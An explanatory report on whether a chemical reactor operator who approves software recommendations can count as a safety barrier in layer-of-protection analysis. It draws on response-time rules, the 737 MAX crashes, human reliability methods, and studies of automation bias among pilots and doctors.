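Process safety time is the time from the initial failure to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Maximum allowable response time is the part of it that the operator may use, from when the measured value reaches the alarm setting to the last moment when action can still prevent the event.

Bridges and colleagues usually want the maximum allowable response time to be:

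- no more than half the process safety time
- more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room
- more than 10 minutes if somebody has to go out into the plant.

If a reactor takes 30 minutes to go from the first fault to a runaway, the operator therefore gets 15. The following must fit into that time:

detection time + decision time + time to carry out the action ≤ maximum allowable response time

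Assessors' estimates of decision time vary a good deal, so Bridges and colleagues use fixed values of 5 minutes for a clear signal in a simple process and 10 minutes for a complex process that needs diagnosis. Both values assume that the operator has a troubleshooting guide. An operator's response to a novel fault, for which no guide exists, cannot be part of a LOPA barrier. This rule excludes many of the dangerous recommendations that an operator could catch only by ingenuity. If the operator has less than 15 minutes in total, Bridges and colleagues also require a calculation or site data to support a PFD of 0.1, because they no longer accept expert judgement as sufficient.

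The fuel-storage guidance gives an example of converting response time into a physical margin. Petrol rises in a tank at 2.43 metres an hour, and the tank has no automatic trip. The company timed its staff in emergency exercises and allowed a cautious ten minutes for every tank. The level rises 0.4 metres in that time, so the alarm must sound at least that far below the overflow point. According to the guidance, analysts should also consider a new operator, or an experienced one who has never seen the alarm, because people who know the plant well tend to think the right response is obvious.

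At the reactor, the operator easily passes the time test when feed increases require approval. With a 10-minute veto window, the maximum allowable response time is 10 minutes. Suppose the operator takes 1 minute to notice a recommendation, 10 minutes to diagnose the situation and 1 minute to object. The total is 12 minutes, so the operator fails. A written limit and a separate reading might cut diagnosis to 5 minutes and the total to 7. The operator would then pass, but only if no second recommendation arrives at the same moment.

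### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing based part of the 737 MAX's safety assessment on a pilot response that two crews did not give in practice. The aircraft's MCAS system pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people respectively, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency.

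Boeing relied on the pilots as the barrier against an unwanted nose-down movement. It assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once with the ordinary controls and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore classed the failure as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a higher class would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed the design's problems.

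Indonesia's investigators reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. According to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, both the accident crew and the crew that had met the same fault the evening before took about eight. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) gave the assumption as four seconds and found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator and had called the condition "catastrophic". CBS News dates that test to 2012 and reports that six internal documents recorded the result. Boeing did not tell the American aviation regulator, the FAA, about the result. The company therefore had a measurement that contradicted its assumption years before the first crash, although a single pilot's time is a warning rather than a reliable average.

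Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses did not match how crews responded when several alerts came at once. The crew was also not an independent barrier, because the fault that started the sequence also made the problem harder to diagnose.

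Slow reactions only partly explain the crashes. The Lion Air crew repeatedly countered the nose-down movement for about six minutes before losing control. The previous evening's crew had switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, and landed safely. The Indonesian report, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, describes interactions that the accident crew "did not understand or know how to resolve". Engineers should therefore measure response time up to the action that ends the danger, not the operator's first reaction, and include in the test the other alarms that the fault would set off.

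### Auditability: records of the check, not just the click

The fuel-storage guidance lists four questions about every layer: how its performance can degrade, what somebody must check to make sure that it has not, how often they must check it, and how the company knows that the checks take place.

The usual approval log records that the operator clicked "approve" at 03:14, but not whether he or she compared the recommendation with anything first. If the procedure requires the operator to enter the temperature reading from a separate instrument and the limit before approving, an auditor can compare those entries with the instrument's own record and easily find an operator who typed in the same number all night.

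The guidance gives no credit for informal checks, even useful ones, because staff can drop them without anyone noticing. For example, many good operators glance at a neighbouring gauge before approving a change, but that habit can count only after the plant writes it into a procedure.

One dangerous recommendation a year provides almost no evidence of how well the operator performs, so the guidance also calls for a drill or another human equivalent of the functional test for hardware. Bridges and colleagues suggest auditing this testing after one year and then every five years. Five years seems too long for the reactor, because the supplier may update the software many times between audits.

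### The reactor with two different operators

Suppose the automatic trip already has its own temperature probe, and the software still needs the operator's approval. One operator sees only the software's screen, while another has the written table of feed limits and a reading from a separate probe that neither the software nor the trip uses.

| Test | Software's screen only | Separate reading and written limit |
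|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | None | A separate probe |
| Sign of danger | None | A feed rate above the limit |
| Result of refusing an increase | Feed stays steady | Feed stays steady |
| Time under approval | No set limit | No set limit |
| Record | The click | The reading, the limit and the click |
| Lowest PFD the plant may claim | 1 | 0.1 |
| Runaways per year | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

The first operator gets no credit, so the plant remains at ten times the tolerable frequency. A PFD of 1 is somewhat pessimistic, because an experienced operator would notice a recommendation to triple the feed. The plant could claim some credit for the operator catching such gross errors if it could show how many of the dangerous recommendations are that obvious. Without that evidence, the guidance is to claim none.

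The second operator may qualify, in which case the plant just meets its target. But 0.1 is only the best figure the rules allow, and the plant still has to estimate how often this operator would miss a dangerous recommendation.

The result is also fragile. Suppose one dangerous recommendation in ten involves a concentrated feed, which the table cannot show. Those cases alone contribute 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.00001 runaways a year, which equals the entire target. The other nine-tenths add 0.000009, so the total is nearly twice the tolerable frequency.

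The plant might try to save money by showing the operator the reading from the trip's probe instead of buying a second probe. If half of the trip's failures come from that probe reading low, an operator who relies on it will be misled in those same cases. The chance that the operator and the trip both fail then rises from 0.001 to 0.0055 (0.005 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.1), and the runaway frequency rises to more than five times the target.

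An independent device could compare the feed rate with the limit instead of a person, and block any rate above it. Bridges and colleagues give such devices a PFD between 0.1 and 0.01. If the plant can write the limit down, it should at least consider automating the check. The operator could then concentrate on problems that the table doesn't cover, although LOPA would give little or no credit for that work.

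### The dispute over credit for people

HSE accepts in principle that an operator can be a barrier, but its specialists reject many of the claims companies make. Slides by Chambers, who assessed such studies for HSE, list three situations in which HSE refuses credit. The operator may act through equipment that belongs to another barrier, rely on the ordinary control system's sensor and display, or have other demands on their time, and few control rooms avoid all three.

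Chambers also criticises the evidence. Analysts often worked at a desk without finding out how operators did the job. They rarely broke the task down into steps, and they borrowed error rates from unrelated situations. Even if the initial estimate is sound, the operator may not remain as reliable in later years. Chambers adds that engineers who are preoccupied with the number can be distracted from finding barriers against the errors.

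Bridges and colleagues, who are process safety consultants, think many companies refuse to count people as barriers out of prejudice. They argue that instruments fail too and that people can spot false alarms. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) gives a more practical reason, that human error is hard to estimate and measure. Bridges and colleagues say measuring it takes little effort. Three companies ran 98 drills on 12 alarm responses, each taking less than 15 minutes, and the operators carried out every response correctly and in time.

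They do not, however, accept that a procedure and a training programme are enough to justify a PFD of 0.1. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) criticises abuses throughout the chemical industry and "dangerous precedents" in a CCPS guideline book whose main author until 2012 was Bridges. Both sides require independence, and neither would accept an operator who sees only the software's screen as a barrier. They disagree mainly about how much shared equipment to tolerate and how much good drill results can reassure an assessor.

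Engineers also disagree about whether a person can ever receive a credit of more than ten. Derbyshire argues in *The Use of an Operator as a SIL 1 component* that IEC 61511 does not let a person replace the sensor, logic unit or valve of an automatic safety system, although analysts may credit a sufficiently independent operator separately in LOPA. HSE reads the standard as allowing an operator to be part of such a system if the whole arrangement meets the standard's requirements. The reactor needs only a credit of ten, so this disagreement does not affect its assessment.

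The drills are weaker evidence for the reactor than they first appear. The person running each drill handed the operator a card naming the alarm, so they tested diagnosis and action but not detection. An operator who approves recommendations has to spot the dangerous one before the training can help. Bridges and colleagues make a good case for crediting a practised response to a clear alarm, but the reactor operator comes close to that situation only with the separate probe and the written limit.

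## Estimating how often the operator will miss a dangerous recommendation

With only one dangerous recommendation a year, the plant would need decades of records to measure how often an operator with a separate temperature reading and a written feed limit misses one. Engineers instead use a family of methods called human reliability analysis to estimate the human error probability (HEP). This is the chance that a person fails at a given task on a given occasion. At the reactor, the task is to recognise and refuse a dangerous recommendation, so the HEP is the probability that the operator fails to do so.

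### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

An operator who approves every recommendation without checking it is right 14,599 times out of 14,600. The table compares this operator with one who catches 90 per cent of dangerous recommendations but also refuses 2 per cent of sound ones.

| | Approves everything | Checks each one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations refused per year | 0 | 292 |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 98% |
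| Miss probability | 1 | 0.1 |
| Runaways per year | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

An operator can have higher accuracy than another and still be useless as a barrier. Sound recommendations outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that accuracy depends almost entirely on how the operator handles the sound ones. The miss probability is the probability that the operator fails to catch a recommendation that is dangerous, so sound recommendations don't affect it.

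Confusing the two measures can cause a very large error. The operator who approves everything makes one wrong decision in 14,600. Entering 1/14,600 as the PFD would give one runaway in 146 million years instead of the correct one in 10,000 years.

The plant should still record the wrong refusals. They reduce production. At 292 a year, a supervisor sees one on most days, whereas the operator catches a dangerous recommendation at most about once a year. If refusals start to fall, the software may have improved, or the operator may have stopped checking.

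### Where the figure of 0.1 comes from

The customary 0.1 is more a convention than a measurement. LOPA analysts usually work in factors of ten, and 0.1 is the smallest such step. It also roughly matches older nuclear research. Bridges and colleagues cite work by the American human-factors specialist Alan Swain, which suggests that a control room operator has a 90 per cent chance of diagnosing a fault correctly when given ten minutes.

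HSE's typical figure is also 0.1. Its best figure, 0.01, applies only if the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, keeps monitoring and reviewing them, and has alarm equipment reliable enough to support the claim. Once a company claims better than 0.1, HSE treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system, which must meet an international reliability standard.

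Bridges and colleagues put the lowest failure rate anyone has observed for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at about one in ten "or a little better", and only where the company controls working conditions very well. The rate HSE considers typical is therefore close to the best that Bridges and colleagues expect. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, describe a Dow Chemical tool that tests in about 15 minutes whether an operator's response deserves a credit of ten. The tool does not cover a credit of 100.

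For a response that allows at least 15 minutes, Bridges and colleagues accept 0.1 without a calculation if three more conditions hold:

- The operator has explicit criteria and instructions.
- An emergency response does not need several people.
- The operator gets feedback that the response is working.

The reactor operator's job does not meet the last condition. When the operator refuses a recommendation, the valve stays where it was, and nothing shows whether the refusal prevented a runaway reaction or delayed a sound change. Plant staff therefore have to calculate which of the two happened.

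### THERP and its values for checkers

The oldest method still in wide use is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The analyst breaks a task into small steps, looks up a human error probability for each and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The analyst then combines the probabilities, allowing for the chance that somebody notices an error and corrects it. The handbook includes values for how often a person fails to notice someone else's mistake.

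| Type of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 0.1 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 |
| One-off check when something has alerted the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that requires active work, such as a special measurement | 0.01 |
| Check by the second member of a two-person team on a routine task | 0.5 |

The value for a routine check with written materials, 0.1, fits an operator who compares each recommendation with a table of limits. Choosing 0.01 because the operator also reads a separate gauge would be optimistic, since that value is meant for someone who has to make a special measurement. An operator who checks the same gauge 20 times a shift can easily look at it without taking in the number.

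These values are also very uncertain. Swain and Guttmann gave them an uncertainty factor of five in either direction, so 0.1 could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5. They treated the tabulated value as the median of a lopsided (lognormal) distribution, whose mean is higher, about 0.16. An analyst calculating the expected number of runaways per year should strictly use the mean, and the result would then exceed the reactor's limit.

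Checks may also be much less independent in practice than written policy requires. Human Reliability (2024), a British consultancy, summarises a hospital study in which Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medication. The nurses complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90 per cent of the time, but checked independently in only 1 per cent of administrations. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between mandatory double-checking and medication errors. An analyst who relied on the written policy would have assumed that nurses were making independent checks when they hardly ever did.

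### A worked estimate with SPAR-H

SPAR-H, a simpler method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, uses two base rates and eight multipliers in place of THERP's long tables. The base HEP is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, explain that "diagnosis" covers all the mental work, even simply deciding to act, and that an analyst should normally include both parts:

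HEP = 0.01 × diagnosis multipliers + 0.001 × action multipliers

The table applies the diagnosis multipliers to the reactor operator under approval. One column describes a rested operator whose feed limit depends only on temperature. The other adds two ordinary weaknesses: the limit also depends on feed concentration, and the operator is near the end of a 12-hour night shift.

| Factor | No weaknesses | Two weaknesses | Reason |
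|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 1 | 1 | The software sets no limit, but the operator has other work |
| Stress | 1 | 1 | Nothing seems wrong yet |
| Complexity | 1 | **2** | The operator has to combine several values |
| Experience and training | 1 | 1 | More than six months, including abnormal conditions |
| Procedures | 1 | 1 | A written limit exists |
| Ergonomics | 1 | 1 | The separate reading is beside the screen |
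| Fitness for duty | 1 | **5** | Fatigue |
| Work processes | 1 | 1 | Shift handovers are adequate |
| Diagnosis HEP | 0.01 | 0.1 | |
| Action HEP | 0.001 | 0.005 | Fatigue also affects the action |
| Total | 0.011 | 0.105 | |

The more complex limit alone would give an HEP of 0.021, and fatigue alone would give 0.055. Together they raise it to 0.105, just over the 0.1 that the reactor can tolerate. Whaley and colleagues suggest that an analyst may rate a person's fitness as degraded in the early hours of the morning, even if that person is used to night shifts.

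A badly placed gauge alone would raise the rested operator's HEP from 0.011 to 0.101. SPAR-H assigns poor ergonomics a multiplier of 10, and Whaley and colleagues give the example of an instrument that a person cannot see from where they work the controls.

With all three weaknesses, the diagnosis multipliers come to 2 × 5 × 10, or 100, and the diagnosis HEP to 1. SPAR-H has a correction for such cases, because simple multiplication can produce probabilities above 1:

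corrected HEP = base × multipliers ÷ (base × (multipliers − 1) + 1)

Here it gives 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.5, so a tired operator with a complicated table and a gauge on the wrong wall would miss about half the dangerous recommendations.

The more complex limit can still be the better choice. If one dangerous recommendation in ten involves a concentrated feed, an operator whose table ignores concentration misses all of those, and even a rested operator's overall miss probability is 0.9 × 0.011 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.11. If the laboratory measures the concentration of each delivery and the table allows for it, the probability falls to 0.021.

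### Judgements that change the SPAR-H result

SPAR-H also has multipliers below 1, which a plant may be tempted to use. High experience (0.5), good ergonomics (0.5) and good work processes (0.8) would together cut the diagnosis HEP from 0.01 to 0.002, well below the lowest figure HSE allows. Whaley and colleagues want clear evidence that work processes improve performance before an analyst rates them as good. Good communication within a crew does not by itself justify the 0.8 multiplier.

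Whaley and colleagues reserve a still larger reduction for cases where the diagnosis is obvious. The event must be single and simple, have clear indications, and be one that operators have met before, at least in training, so a dangerous recommendation that looks like all the others does not qualify.

Extra time can also lower the human error probability (HEP), but for diagnosis it has to exceed 30 minutes. An operator who spends about five minutes on each of 20 recommendations is not using that extra time, even if an analyst could argue that it is available because the software sets no deadline for approval. A ten-minute veto window is too short to lower the HEP and may raise it.

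An analyst can also be too pessimistic. If a task takes a long time because it is complex, penalising both complexity and lack of time may count the same difficulty twice. Whaley and colleagues advise penalising both only if each would affect performance on its own.

SPAR-H errs the other way when information is missing. If the analyst does not know enough to rate a factor, the method assigns it a multiplier of 1, the same as for normal conditions. An engineer who has never visited the control room could enter "insufficient information" for all eight factors and get an HEP of 0.011. An assessor should therefore ask which multipliers of 1 are based on observation.

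### HEART and the effect of practice

Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, date HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, to 1986. The British ergonomist J. C. Williams developed it. The analyst chooses the description that best fits the task from a short list, each with a base HEP, and then adds conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what share of the full effect applies:

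HEP = base × ((maximum multiplier − 1) × share + 1)

Two of the descriptions could fit the reactor operator. A routine, highly practised task that needs little skill has a base HEP of 0.02, and a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention has a base HEP of 0.09. One relevant condition, a weak signal that is hard to tell from its background, can multiply the base HEP by up to 10. If the analyst judges that 40 per cent of this effect applies, the multiplier is (10 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, or 4.6. The HEP is then 0.09 for the routine task and 0.41 for the hurried one, so whether the operator qualifies for a credit of ten depends on which description the analyst chooses.

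HEART's lowest base value, 0.00002, applies to people who respond to a command with the help of an automated supervisory system that interprets the situation accurately. Although this resembles work with a recommendation system, the value does not cover dangerous recommendations, because in those cases the system has misinterpreted the situation.

Bridges and colleagues use a modified version of SPAR-H that also accounts for practice. It starts from a lowest HEP of 0.0008 and multiplies it by a factor that depends on P, the number of times a year that a person responds to the same alarm, in drills or in earnest:

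practice factor = (250 ÷ P)^0.6 + 0.4 × (P ÷ 1,000)²

If four operators share the reactor job, each faces a dangerous recommendation once in four years on average. P is then 0.25, which gives a practice factor of 63 and a human error probability (HEP) of 0.05. Bridges and colleagues multiply the HEP by 5 for 12-hour days, which raises it to 0.25, and they give the operator no credit as a safety barrier when the HEP is above 0.1. If each operator also practised once a month, the HEP would fall to about 0.025, even with the long shifts.

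The formula can give a misleading result if the analyst counts the wrong events. Each of the four operators handles about 3,650 recommendations a year, and using that number for P would give an HEP of 0.0044 before the multiplier for long shifts. But nearly all those recommendations are sound, so the operator has had plenty of practice approving them and almost none refusing a dangerous one.

### When the software's error makes the operator's error more likely

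The estimates so far assume that whatever misled the software does not also mislead the operator. THERP's formulas for dependence between two tasks start from N, the HEP for the second task if the two were unrelated. The table gives the results for N = 0.1, the customary value, and N = 0.01, HSE's best figure, along with an arrangement at the reactor that could justify each level of dependence.

| Dependence | Formula | N = 0.1 | N = 0.01 | Arrangement at the reactor |
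|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.01 | The operator works out a feed rate from separate data before seeing the software's |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.06 | Separate reading and written limit |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.15 | Separate reading, no written limit |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Own calculation from the software's reading |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | The software's screen only |

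Each formula is a weighted average. At low dependence, the operator is certain to fail in one case in 20 and has the ordinary HEP in the other 19. At moderate dependence, failure is certain in one case in seven, and at high dependence in one case in two.

At moderate dependence, the miss probability therefore cannot fall below about 0.14, however careful the operator is. The reactor requires 0.1 or lower, so better training cannot make up for a missing written limit. At low dependence, the miss probability can reach 0.1 only if the operator's own human error probability is no more than about 0.05. The customary value of 0.1 gives a miss probability of 0.145, which is too high.

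Low dependence raises the SPAR-H estimates for the limit that allows for concentration. The rested operator's HEP rises from 0.021 to 0.07, and the tired operator's from 0.105 to 0.15. If half the dangerous recommendations reach a tired operator, the average miss probability is 0.11, slightly above the limit.

Swain and Guttmann made these formulas for linked human tasks, such as setting two valves in a row or checking a colleague's work, and chose the weights largely by judgement. They had no data on people who approve a computer's recommendations. Applying the formulas to software and its operator is reasonable to the extent that their errors are linked in the same way. Whaley and colleagues quote the argument that two human actions are closely connected when both depend on the same plant indications. Software and an operator who rely on one temperature probe also share an indication.

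THERP treats small steps as dependent unless the analyst can justify independence. For whole tasks, Whaley and colleagues assume independence unless the analyst finds a reason for dependence, such as misleading feedback or a situation that triggers a well-rehearsed response because it resembles a familiar one. Both could apply to a dangerous recommendation among thousands of sound ones. THERP's assumption is safer for assessing an operator who approves recommendations, because the operator usually sees the software's answer before forming a view.

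A plant may be able to replace the borrowed weights with its own, because software makes many harmless errors for each dangerous one, and engineers can check how many of the harmless ones came from data that the operator also relied on. If three in 20 did, the miss probability with an ordinary HEP of 0.1 is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 0.235. This assumes that harmless and dangerous errors have similar causes, which the engineers would need to check. If the analysis already lists the shared-probe cases separately with a PFD of 1, engineers should not also raise the dependence level for the remaining cases because of that probe, since that would count the same link twice.

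### How far the methods and analysts disagree

The estimates below all describe an operator with a separate reading and a written limit that depends only on temperature. None includes dependence.

| Method and judgement | HEP |
|---|---|
| THERP, check with a special measurement | 0.01 |
| SPAR-H, rested operator | 0.011 |
| SPAR-H, tired operator | 0.055 |
| HEART, routine task with a weak signal | 0.09 |
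| THERP, routine check with written materials | 0.1 |
| Bridges and colleagues, 12-hour shifts without drills | 0.25 |
| HEART, hurried task with a weak signal | 0.41 |

The highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest. Some of the spread reflects real differences in working conditions, such as fatigue. But the two THERP values differ tenfold only because of how the analyst classifies a glance at a gauge.

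Regulators have long known about this problem. The NRC's draft *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* found that practitioners were inconsistent and that different methods often gave different results. The NRC later helped develop another method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce variation between analysts.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. Boring and Blackman traced most of SPAR-H's multipliers back to THERP, so similar estimates from the two methods may simply reflect the same judgements from 1983.

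An assessor can reduce the problem by having two analysts watch the operator at work, make separate estimates and justify each multiplier. The assessor should then check whether the decision would be the same at both ends of the range. For the reactor, the decision would differ because the required 0.1 lies inside the range. These methods are more dependable for comparing arrangements than for estimating an exact HEP. For example, moving a gauge into view is an improvement whether the true HEP falls from 0.1 to 0.01 or from 0.4 to 0.04.

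In November 2025, the NRC invited comments on IDHEAS-DEP, new guidance for analysing dependence, or how one human failure affects the next. In response, *Comment on Research Information Letter Report* (Joshi, 2026) proposes using AI to help make such assessments. Using AI to assess dependence is a different problem from estimating how often a person will accept wrong advice from AI.

None of SPAR-H's eight factors directly covers trust in software that has been right thousands of times. The closest is fitness for duty, where Whaley and colleagues include people who are overconfident in their own abilities. An analyst could stretch this to cover overconfidence in the software and apply the multiplier of 5, which would raise the rested operator's HEP to about 0.055. But the same multiplier also covers fever and lack of sleep, and 0.055 is far below the 86 per cent of dangerous commands that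 the testers in Anthropic's experiment let through.

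## Correcting the estimate for over-reliance

Most methods of human reliability analysis describe a person who reads instruments and follows a procedure. The reactor operator does this too, but the screen already shows a recommendation from software that has been right thousands of times. To correct the estimate for its effect, an engineer needs experiments in which researchers gave people wrong automated advice and counted how many accepted it. The best-known early experiments used simulated cockpits, and most of the recent ones tested doctors.

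### How reliable software changes the operator's checking

Operators must divide their attention among many tasks, and people tend to look where looking has been useful before. Checking the software rarely turns up a problem. At five minutes a check, the operators would spend about 1,200 hours checking for each dangerous recommendation that arrives. When an alarm sounds or a pump needs restarting, they will naturally take the time from those checks, and almost always nothing bad happens. Stein calls the resulting habit learned carelessness, in which people become used to a system's high reliability and accept its output with little scrutiny.

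Advice also replaces the search for evidence. An operator choosing a feed rate unaided must check the temperature, its recent trend and the feed, and may notice an odd reading in the process, while one who starts from a recommended rate needs only a reason to agree with it. Stein adds that people look less widely for other explanations once a system has suggested the likely problem. If the software attributes a rising temperature to warm cooling water, the operator may find the water slightly warm and never consider whether the feed is too concentrated.

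Dangerous recommendations are harder to recognise because they are rare, even when the operator looks. Suppose a gauge gives an odd reading that is 100 times as likely with a dangerous recommendation as with a sound one. Because only one recommendation in 14,600 is dangerous, the chance that this one is dangerous is still only about 0.7 per cent. An operator who ignores the reading will be right 993 times in 1,000. Refusing would still be the better choice, since a needless refusal loses a little production and a wrong approval could start a runaway. But the operator has seen lost production many times and has probably never seen a runaway.

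These effects can develop within a single shift, long before an operator has lost any skill.

### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers divide the mistakes that follow from over-reliance into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to.

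Approving a dangerous feed increase is an error of commission. An error of omission would occur if the reactor started to warm, the software recommended nothing and the operator assumed from this that the reactor was safe. The calculation so far leaves this case out because its initiating event is a dangerous recommendation. A full study would list the missing recommendation as a separate initiating event, with its own frequency and miss probability.

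The operator's separate temperature reading and written limit may give little protection against omissions. If the operator reads the gauge only to check a recommendation, 20 recommendations in 12 hours mean one reading every 36 minutes on average. A reactor that takes 30 minutes to run away could do so between two readings.

The distinction matters less under a veto window, where doing nothing also lets a dangerous change through.

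### The early experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

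After about 20 minutes, the participants whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. Steady reliability, and not just high reliability, therefore seems to reduce monitoring, and the reactor software's record has been steady for far longer than 20 minutes.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people on the monitoring task alone, and they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. People could spot the failures but stopped looking for them when they had other work. An operator who runs the reactor while checking recommendations is in the riskier position, and a plant that adds duties to the job because "the software does most of it" increases the risk.

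Stein recounts that in Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's research on automation bias, pilots in realistic cockpit simulations followed incorrect automated recommendations that contradicted both their own earlier assessments and other evidence in front of them. Some had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but in the simulator they did. Assessors should therefore give little weight to what operators say they would do with a dangerous recommendation. Adding a second person may not help much either. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag.

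In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and bias together. They treated the two as overlapping results of how people allocate attention, and concluded that both affect experts as well as novices. If the causes overlap, an engineer who corrects separately for complacency and bias will probably count part of the effect twice, so a single correction for over-reliance is safer.

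### What happens when automation does more of the task

The degree of automation (DOA) is how much of a task is automated. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload, but they knew less about the state of the system and did worse when the automation failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

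The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The degree of automation had a correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a failure. The pattern was much stronger in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, although only two of them had measured it.

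The reactor software is on the less favourable side of that boundary because it recommends a feed rate. A display that predicted the temperature for any feed rate the operator entered would be on the more favourable side, but it would take longer to use, which is presumably why the plant bought the recommendation software.

These correlations cannot give a miss probability. They are based on rankings, so they describe how consistently performance worsened, not by how much. Most of the participants were students. "Failure" meant the automation broke down completely and the person had to take over, whereas the reactor operator has to notice that working software has made a bad recommendation.

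Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on licensed nuclear crews, who are much more like the reactor operator. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator with different degrees of automation. As automation increased, they became more aware of the plant's condition and handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

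Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Good software might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The experiment measured awareness by asking which readings were important, not what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased.

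No one in the stuck-valve experiment had to catch a software mistake, so the reply is convincing on the point that matters most for the reactor. But the lumberjack effect still lacks good evidence from real control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* adds some support for automation in complex control work. Workload fell as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. However, a disruption that the automation handles correctly doesn't test how well the operator checks the automation, and neither does a stuck valve.

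### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical trials provide most of the usable figures, because researchers can plant an error in the advice and compare the doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, which Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI.

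Half the physicians received the model's six recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of them. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

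The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the group given flawed advice received it in only half of its cases. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases in that group and 90.5 per cent in the group given only sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, physicians given flawed advice were right in about 62 per cent of cases and wrong in 38 per cent, against 9.5 per cent wrong with sound advice. These physicians had about 12 minutes per case, more than twice the time assumed for a check at the reactor, and had recently been trained in what to look for.

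An experiment with mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

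| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists from wrong suggestions, and it made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. A plant that assesses its operators on ordinary recommendations could therefore find novices as good as veterans and miss a large difference between them when a recommendation is wrong.

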